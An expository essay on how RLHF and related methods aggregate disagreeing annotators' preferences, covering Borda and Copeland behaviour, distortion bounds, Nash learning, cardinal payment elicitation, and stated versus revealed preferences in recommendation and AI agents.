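Developers who use RLHF pool everyone's comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry score to each output, as if all the comparisons came from a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. They don't have to choose a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's. But when annotators really disagree, this method acts as a voting rule, even if developers didn't intend it to.

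### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank outputs exactly as the Borda rule does. Suppose annotators compare outputs for a single prompt. The developer draws each pair at random from a fixed set of sampled outputs, has unlimited comparisons, and can give every output whatever score fits best. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who choose y over z, and σ(d) for 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the Bradley–Terry chance that an output beats a rival whose score is lower by d. An output's Borda score is its average win rate:

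Borda(y) = average of P(y, z) over the sampled outputs z

A comparison of an output with itself counts as a tie, or 50%.

Training looks for the scores r that make the total penalty as small as possible. If the developer raises r(y) by a tiny amount, the average penalty on comparisons between y and z changes in proportion to

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)

which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) reduces the total penalty, so these differences cancel out across all the alternatives z. Each output's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate:

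average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = Borda(y)

The left side of the equality depends on y only through r(y), and rises with r(y). One output therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the equality in 1929, in work on tournament results.

The fit matches averages and can be wrong about every single pair. Suppose six of ten annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

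| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first output | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, in both the data and the predictions. B therefore gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. The reinforcement learning stage then favours B, because the higher an output's score, the more this stage raises its probability relative to the starting model.

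B wins here because nobody ranks it last. The Borda rule ranks divisive outputs below those that most people find acceptable compared with most alternatives. That can be a sensible compromise if A would badly serve the four people who rank it last. Critics object that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Developers can also change the rule unintentionally by reducing the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label, as many do before fitting scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to those labels ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both rivals by six votes to four, so A would now come first.

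### How the sampled alternatives change the result

Both groups rank C directly below B, so C could be a clumsier wording of B. If the developer had sampled only A and B, A would have won with 60%. Adding C gives B an opponent that it always beats, and B overtakes A even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

This is a practical problem because the number of paraphrases of each answer depends mostly on how the developer generated and filtered the sample. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a correction that weights each output by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled output. Paraphrases of the same answer therefore split the weight of their region. They proved that, with this weighting, adding a near-copy to the sample hardly changes the scores.

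With the correction, the difficulty becomes choosing the measure of distance, since two answers about a drug dose can be nearly identical in wording but have very different consequences. The proof also requires win rates to change gradually as the text changes, so it doesn't cover annotators who always reject the clumsier of two almost identical answers, as they do in the example.

### What a win rate leaves out

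Even a perfect record of win rates doesn't show which output gives people more utility on average. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. A then wins half of the comparisons. Now suppose that 40% of people gain 5 units of utility from A instead of B, while the other 60% lose 1.58. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 99.3% of the comparisons in the first group and 17.1% in the second:

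0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.171 ≈ 0.50

A again wins half of the time, yet choosing A raises average utility by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1.58 ≈ 1.05. If 40% instead lose 5 and 60% gain 1.58, A still wins half of the time, but choosing it lowers average utility by about 1.05.

The shape of the curve causes this problem. A gain of 1.58 moves a person's chance of choosing A by 33 percentage points from an even chance. A gain of 5, more than three times as large, moves it by only 49 points because the chance cannot go above 100%. Large gains therefore change the win rate less per unit than small ones. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises with any curve that isn't a straight line, even with only two responses. Recruiting more annotators would make the estimate of the 50% more precise but provide no further information about utility.

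### The loss that no method can avoid

Knowing that the best output can't be identified still leaves open how much a developer might lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio that they adapt from research on voting:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

They take the worst case over all possible populations and let the number of comparisons grow without limit, which removes sampling error. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where β is the sharpness of people's choices. At a sharpness of 5, someone who gives one output a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

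If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many outputs to choose from. At a sharpness of 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations every method delivers only about 40% of the achievable utility.

The proof constructs such a population. Suppose 2.5% of people assign a utility of 1 to one special output and 0 to all the others. Everyone else assigns 0 to the special output and 0.01 to each of the others. At a sharpness of 5, the minority nearly always chooses the special output, and the majority rejects it slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so every output wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special output has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.010, but a method can only guess from the comparisons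 which output is special.

The formula compares two slopes of the same curve. At a sharpness of 5, a tiny difference in utility changes the win rate at a rate of 1.25 per unit, while a difference of a whole unit changes it by only 0.493. The majority's tiny losses therefore count 2.53 times as much per unit of utility as the minority's large gains (1.25 / 0.493).

This explains why the loss grows as people choose more consistently. If people always picked the output they preferred, however slight the preference, their choices would show only how they rank the outputs. When choices are somewhat random, people pick the output they like less more often if little is at stake, so the frequency of such choices helps indicate how much is at stake.

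The ratio depends on where the scale starts. In the population above, the best output averages only 0.015 more than the others on a scale from 0 to 1. If the zero were half a unit lower, the same outputs would average about 0.52 and 0.51, and the ratio would be 1.03. Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 1 also builds in a comparison between people, as does assuming that everyone has the same sharpness. Under this model, more consistent answers imply stronger preferences, so a meticulous annotator with mild preferences would count for more than a careless one with strong preferences.

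### How far RLHF falls short

The results for RLHF depend on how far training may move the language model. When it may move freely, RLHF ends up always producing the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion then lies somewhere between about β, for large β, and the square of the unavoidable factor, which is 6.4 at a sharpness of 5. For people who rank all the options, Alipour and Goyal later lowered the upper limit for the Borda rule to exactly twice the unavoidable factor:

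| Sharpness | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Loss that no method can avoid | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

They found the same upper limit for the Copeland rule. Counting only first choices is much worse. With enough options, its loss can grow exponentially with sharpness, because similar options split the vote.

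In practice, developers penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, and this can make RLHF's loss much larger when annotators mostly compare outputs that the model rarely produces. In one example, the sharpness is 5 and there are three outputs, A, B and C. For 97% of people, A is worth 0.2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. On average, A is worth 0.19 and B is worth 0.03.

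A and B both nearly always lose to C. But B beats C 3.6% of the time, while A beats C only 3.2% of the time, because the 3% of people who love B almost always choose it. In direct comparisons, A beats B 71% of the time. If A and B are each compared with C 150 times as often as with each other, the direct comparisons have little effect on the scores, and B scores higher than A. This would do no harm if the model could switch to C, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and training has to keep the model close to that starting point, training mainly shifts probability from A to B, which is worth less than a sixth as much to people on average.

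Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with sharpness. If the two outputs in each pair aren't drawn independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large at any given sharpness. They add that this should worry the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site used the same Bradley–Terry fit for its leaderboard and deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often.

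In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and isn't a basic property of RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to

β × log(largest ratio between an output's probability in the comparison data and in the starting model)

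Because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the mismatch, it only doubles when a thousandfold mismatch becomes a millionfold one (the logarithm rises from 6.9 to 13.8). When the comparisons come from the starting model's own outputs, the loss is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

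The reply is convincing about the exponential loss, and its practical advice to developers is to collect comparisons of answers that their model would actually give. This advice matters most to anyone who trains on a public dataset of other models' answers. But some loss remains even at the best possible order. It grows with sharpness, and the results don't determine its constant factor. The analysis still assumes that everyone's utilities are already comparable.

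### Nash learning as a game between policies

Some developers use the win rates directly instead of the scores. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and the policy produces one answer. A player's payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers their answer minus the chance that the annotator prefers the rival's. The goal of training is to find the equilibrium, a policy that no permitted rival can beat on average.

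In the example with ten annotators, A beats both alternatives by six votes to four, so the equilibrium policy always produces A. In the example with the mismatch, the policy would favour A over B because A wins 71% of their direct comparisons, however rare those comparisons are. When majority preferences form a cycle, every answer loses to another, so the policy mixes several. If three answers form a cycle with equal margins, it produces each a third of the time.

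Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable factor, whatever the starting model, the sampling of pairs or the permitted drift. The argument is short. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half of the time against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. At a sharpness of 5, the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve implies that

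win rate − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × (own average utility) − 0.493 × (rival's average utility)

The left side is at least zero against the best rival, so 1.25 times the equilibrium policy's average utility must be at least 0.493 times the best achievable average utility. The best achievable average utility is therefore at most 2.53 times the equilibrium policy's.

This makes Nash learning the safest choice in the worst case, but not the better choice for every population. Suppose the six annotators who prefer A to B hardly care, while A is useless to the other four. RLHF's choice of B then gives people more utility on average than Nash learning's choice of A. If the six care a great deal and the four only slightly, A is better. Neither method has the information to tell these cases apart. For open-ended text, Nash learning can only approach the equilibrium, by training a model against earlier versions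 of itself.

A guarantee for the average user can leave a minority badly off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the method to chatbots that have some information about each user, such as account settings. Its algorithm can give different groups different mixtures of answers, and it achieves the same worst-case factor within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss.

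They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The best single mixture of coffees would have given the worst-off group 1.08 times the utility it received under the algorithm, compared with 1.28 times under ordinary Nash learning. Both losses are far below the theoretical worst cases. But the experiment treats people's ratings as utilities on a common scale, and the developer has to list the groups in advance.

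### Overruling a unanimous preference

The results so far assume that each output's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, an output that everyone prefers to another always ranks above it, because the Borda rule preserves unanimous preferences. A real reward model computes all scores from the same parameters, so it can't set them independently, but it can score text that no annotator has seen.

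Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can make a reward model reverse a unanimous preference. They studied linear models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide range of alternatives.

An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose the model uses two features, length and accuracy. Everyone values accuracy, but 60% of people also like longer answers and 40% like shorter ones. The developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for the first two pairs below and a tenth as many for the last:

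| How the first answer differs from the second | People who prefer it | Prediction from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer by 1 unit, equally accurate | 60% | 55% |
| Longer by 10 units, more accurate by 1 | 60% | 61% |
| Equally long, more accurate by 0.1 | 100% | 46% |

The fitted weights are about +0.19 for length and −1.43 for accuracy. To predict 60% for the pair that differs by 1 unit, the model needs a positive weight on length. On its own, that weight would predict that an overwhelming majority prefers an answer that is 10 units longer, when only 60% do. A negative weight on accuracy cancels the excess. As a result, the model gets the last pair wrong, but this adds hardly any penalty because the pair is rare and its two answers differ so little.

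Each person in the example has consistent preferences that a linear score could represent. A score with a positive weight on accuracy would also match the unanimous preference, so the failure comes from how the fit trades errors on one pair against errors on another. Later work by other researchers extended the result to richer types of model. These results prove that the failure can occur, but they don't show how often it does. Many developers also train the features as well as the weights, so a large network could learn that extra length stops mattering after a point. But the fit could still favor a common improvement that divides people over a rare one that everyone wants.

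### Asking the same person more than once

The lower limit on distortion applies to every method only when each person makes one comparison. With more comparisons per person, it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning, because both ignore who gave which answer. Extra comparisons help only if the developer uses that information.

Suppose each person compares A with B twice and answers independently each time. If everyone is indifferent, the two answers agree half of the time. In the population where 40% gain 5 from A and 60% lose 1.58, the answers agree 82% of the time, so the developer learns that people have real and opposing preferences. But the answers also agree 82% of the time if 40% lose 5 and 60% gain 1.58. A third comparison lets the developer tell these two populations apart, because about 39.5% of people choose A all three times in the first, where A raises average utility, and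 34.2% do in the second, where A lowers it.

Two comparisons per person can be enough if a developer assumes more about how people's preferences work. Halpern and colleagues review research that treats each person's utility as a weighted sum of an output's features, so a person's choice between one pair of outputs gives some information about their preferences between others. Under some further conditions, a developer can learn how preferences are distributed across the population from two comparisons per person. The developer could then do something other than maximise average utility, such as favour an output worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest.

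Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make no assumption about how utilities relate between people or how tasks relate to each other. They ask how many times the same person must compare the same two models on the same task before a developer can rank models by average utility. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference within its permitted range and average the estimates. If the smallest gap between models shrinks to a tenth of its size, this method needs at least about 100 times as many repeats. With better corrections for bias, the same change adds only a fixed number of repeats, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

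The fixed amount may be large when people almost always choose the same option in repeats of a comparison. A person's true utility difference can be written as an infinite sum, and one of the corrected methods recovers only as many terms of the sum as there are repeats. For a true difference of 5 in the earlier example, 10 repeats would give an average estimate of about 2.9.

Existing data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different questions. Their method also needs repeated answers to be independent, but people remember their earlier answers. Someone who chooses A ten times in a row may have a strong preference or may just want to be consistent.

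Developers can look for signs of how strong a preference is without repeating a question. Response times are easy to record, but in Xing's experiment with tilted bars they gave only a little information about the size of a difference. Developers can also collect ratings, which take less effort than comparisons but often bunch together at the top of the scale, where comparisons can still separate two excellent items. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed budget, using both was more accurate than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm directed comparisons towards them. The neutral point is the same for all ratings, so the model doesn't correct for annotators with different standards.

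### Asking how much an improvement is worth

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers should ask people directly how strong their preferences are. They point out that, even with a single annotator, training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts makes its answers to others worse. In one of their training runs, the model fitted 27% of the validation examples worse than it had at the start. Someone has to decide which improvements justify making other answers worse, and a list of preferred answers doesn't contain that information.

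The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the prompt where model 1 is better and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other prefers model 2. Both developers would make the same choices in every pairwise comparison. An algorithm that receives only those choices must pick the same model for both developers, so it fails one of them.

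The proof assumes that each comparison records only which answer is better. Defenders of RLHF could object that the Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum respond that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, and that a spelling mistake and a dangerous error can produce equal frequencies.

To measure how strongly people preferred one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which took about 6% to 10% longer than simple choices. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that the difference between two answers' scores would match the stated payment. They compared the results with direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains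 a language model on choices without a separate reward model.

On judgments held back from training, the scores trained on payments had a 56% lower squared error than the scores trained on choices. This shows that the annotators' payments were predictable. The result is weak evidence that the payments capture people's real priorities, because the test measures error against more payments of the same kind. The scores trained on choices were also never fitted to payment sizes, so part of their error may come from using different units.

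Another experiment gives better evidence because it tests whether payments predict a judgment that annotators made separately. Annotators saw two versions of a model that differed on three prompts, few enough for them to judge which version they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred version in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on payments favoured the preferred version in 92% of these.

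In another experiment, a reward model replaced people and supplied exact differences in value. Training on these differences produced 50% more reward than training on choices alone. This confirms that the intensity of a preference is useful when a developer knows it precisely, though developers never get such precise measurements from people.

The results of full training on the real payments were mixed:

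| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by another language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments shifted effort from style to substance, as Whitfill and Slocum had predicted. But most of these figures are close to what guessing would achieve, and although a win rate of 5.9% is 55% higher than one of 3.8%, the difference is only 2.1 percentage points.

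The payments also have to reflect how much people value the outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas 5 on a rating scale need not be five times as good as 1. But the annotators only stated amounts, and surveys about birds and oil spills show that stated amounts can stay nearly the same when the stakes grow a hundredfold.

To combine the five annotators' data, Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's payments by that person's standard deviation. They argued that multiplying someone's utilities by a constant leaves their preferences unchanged. This is true for each person separately, but once a developer pools the data, the constants determine how much each person counts. The division is therefore a normalisation, in effect the variance rule, and it can't account for one annotator having more at stake than another. Whitfill and Slocum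 say they aim to serve a single preference, the developer's, and not to combine the preferences of different people. The rule is reasonable for that purpose if the annotators differ only in how freely they spend imaginary money.

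## Stated preferences against observed choices

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators never had to pay what they said an improvement was worth. Economists who distrust such answers prefer revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices. AI developers face a similar decision, because an assistant can learn from a user's instructions or from what the user clicks on, buys and comes back to.

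### What each record can capture

The main argument for observed choices is that people have to live with the results. Someone who says they would pay $80 to save birds loses nothing if it isn't true, while someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay bears the danger. Choices also don't require people to put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. Their past bookings might have shown that they avoid such layovers.

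But people can only reveal preferences between options they have faced. Economists often use wages to estimate how much people value a lower risk of death, since dangerous jobs tend to pay more. This method can't be used for young children, who have no wages, or in places without good employment records. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found only 26 studies of this value in low- and middle-income countries, and none in the poorest group of countries. A government in that group has to ask people directly or extrapolate from richer countries.

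People's statements can also reflect second thoughts about their choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

### Why behaviour does not determine goals

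To learn what the guest wants, the host must separate the guest's goal from the way the guest pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner includes the person's skill, impulsiveness and biases, and it turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

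Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. For any behaviour, we can define a planner that produces it no matter what the reward function is, and this planner fits the evidence perfectly alongside any goal at all. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. All of these explanations fit the guest:

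| What the guest wants | How the guest chooses |
|---|---|
| As many chips as possible | Sensibly |
| To stop after a handful | Gives in to whichever chip is nearest |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits that ignore goals |
| To do exactly what the guest does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly what the guest does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

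When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanations in the last three rows of the table are barely longer than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

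A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it would include details such as how much harder it is for the guest to resist chips than salad. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, so any particular verdict adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

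Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every reward in any realistic explanation, and having the planner reverse the signs back before it acts, gives the same behaviour with a barely longer program. An AI system that adopted the reversed version would work against everything the person wants.

The argument holds for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, as they do in ordinary languages. It does depend on the language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest.

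Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can still make progress by adding assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them. People share many of them, so someone who sees a beginner lose at chess doesn't conclude that the beginner was trying to lose. Researchers have inferred preferences and biases together by specifying in advance which biases to look for, such as short-sighted planning. The Bradley–Terry model also relies on a normative assumption, that people choose an option more often the more they value it.

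The host could also ask the guest what they want. The reply is more behaviour, and it is also consistent with any goal if the guest might be lying or confused. It becomes useful once the host assumes that people usually mean what they say about chips. This is still an assumption, but it is easier to accept than the assumption that people want everything they reach for.

### Engagement and what users want

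Many online platforms rank posts and videos by how likely users are to engage with them, which assumes that people want whatever they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues model what happens when a platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit. Each item is worth v to it on average, but seeing the item means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user would like to leave, but each item triggers the impulse to look at one more with probability p.

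The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side then adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.2 and W is 1. The platform can lengthen an average session from 10 items to 12 in two ways:

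| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.917 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop looking at | 0.90 | 0.667 | 12 | 0 |

The platform sees the same increase in both cases. If it makes the content in the last row any harder to resist, the expected benefit becomes negative, the user stops visiting, and session length falls from 12 to 0 without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the platform changes only p, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

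Items that are harder to resist can also be more valuable. If v = 1.2 + 0.4p, the benefit rises to 3 when sessions average 11 items, then falls to 0 at about 15.4, the longest average the user will accept. In this case, longer sessions are a sign of greater benefit only until they average 11 items.

Return visits are better evidence than session length, because the reflective side decides whether to come back. But a visit shows only that the user doesn't expect to be worse off, and the user visits in all three rows of the table. The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. That is plausible for someone who regrets most of their evenings online, but less so for someone who enjoys silly videos and feels guilty only because other people disapprove.

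### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now X. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would take actions such as replying to a tweet, reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the latest tweets from accounts they followed.

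In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each participant saw the tweets collected for them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The political tweets it selected were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier too (by 0.37). So engagement was a fairly reasonable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics.

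People may deny wanting hostile tweets because admitting it would look bad. Even so, Twitter couldn't have found the difference from engagement alone, because the political tweets had already been selected for engagement.

Milli and colleagues then built a timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers found they could avoid much of this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. This gives a better result for society, but it adds a goal the users had not stated.

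The timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement. A platform choosing from millions might therefore find civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

### Instructing an AI agent or showing it choices

Ellis and Huang tested whether a person's past choices or written instructions better prepare an AI agent to choose for them. They analysed data from 267 American adults, each of whom made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent received the person's choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Both agents were versions of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. An agent's decision could determine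 a participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to take care.

| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions was statistically significant but small, at about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general choose. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the difficult questions or from questions designed to reveal Allais-type behaviour. Easy questions helped less because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

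Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's own. They suggest that the relevant information can be put into words, but that people struggle to do so. This is only partial evidence, because Claude wrote its instructions from the choices themselves. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the same, its instructions were no better than people's own.

The averages hide large differences between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the one with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them. When one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Letting users pick the method they prefer would therefore do little to solve the problem.

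The test measured success by later choices, which favours choice data. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and two were old questions with ten times the stakes. If someone writes "always take the higher average payment" but tends to take the safe option, an agent that copies the habit scores better than one that follows the rule, even if the person would endorse the rule on reflection.

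The same doubt applies to the results for people who made Allais-type choices. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none of these patterns. For those who showed four, the agent given their choices had an estimated advantage of about 7 percentage points. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But if some of the choices were mistakes, the agent was learning to repeat them, and the test counted each repetition as a success. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about their Allais choices in 1974, some changed their minds.

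Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices conflict, for example because the person gives too much weight to the present. A fairer test would show people the cases where the two agents disagree and ask which decision they would stand by. An agent with records of both statements and choices needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. In such conflicts, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

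### Stated priorities and ratings of answers

Many AI assistants let users describe the kind of answers they want. The working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM dataset to check whether such descriptions match the answers people rate highly. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was that an AI system be factual, safe, creative and so on. The paper compares these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 answers. Those ratings are also stated preferences, but they concern particular answers rather than general qualities.

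Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same prompt, those a standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote them. Answers with lists and headings scored higher, and those with refusals or disclaimers scored lower.

Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities in the survey directly from the text of the answers. Participants who gave a quality more priority did not reliably favour answers that scored higher on the matching text measure. But many of these measures were crude. The one for factual and informative answers counted numbers and capitalised words, and it barely correlated with how informative people found an answer.

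The researchers got a different result when they used other participants' opinions of each model. People who gave a quality higher priority did prefer models that others considered strong in it, by about 0.9 points for each standard deviation of priority. The association disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so a general preference for better models does not explain it. People's stated priorities therefore contain real information, though their effect is small compared with the effect of length.

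Specific requests better predicted how much someone valued length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their general priorities added no detectable information. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness.

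Knowing more about a person hardly improved predictions of which answers they would prefer. A model trained on everyone's ratings ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding their written feedback raised it by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the whole group, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points. People differed in lasting ways, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure their individual tastes.

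The ratings don't show why participants preferred longer answers. Participants judged these answers more factual and informative. They may have wanted the extra detail, or they may have mistaken length for substance. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the first explanation attributes the preference for length to the goal and the second to the planner, and both fit the ratings. To tell them apart, a researcher could check whether the longer answers contained more correct information, and whether people still preferred them after learning the result.

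### A survey that helped set an objective

GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, has used stated preferences to decide what to fund. It compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, so it needs to weigh preventing a death against raising someone's income, using values it calls moral weights. Its staff used to set these weights, but they knew little about the lives of the people the charities serve. In 2019 it funded a survey in which the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people in poor households in Kenya and Ghana.

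Redfern and colleagues describe two kinds of question. In the first, respondents said what they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death or their child's. The interviewers first taught them about probability with pictures and tested their understanding. They also let respondents spread the imagined payments over ten years because few had savings. In the second, respondents had to choose for a community, either between programs that saved people of different ages or between saving lives and giving families cash.

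The interviewers varied the number of people that each program would help. If someone prefers saving one life to giving 50 cash transfers, but prefers giving 100 transfers to saving the life, a life is worth between 50 and 100 transfers to them. These questions use numbers of people instead of tiny probabilities, and the answer doesn't depend on what the respondent can afford. But if someone always chooses to save the life, however many transfers are on offer, their answers set no upper limit on how many transfers a life is worth to them.

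The researchers estimated from the questions about personal risk that respondents valued preventing one death at between $66,795 and $90,453, adjusted for price differences between countries. These values were higher than estimates extrapolated from rich countries. Answers to the community questions gave similar values overall but showed a much stronger preference for saving young children.

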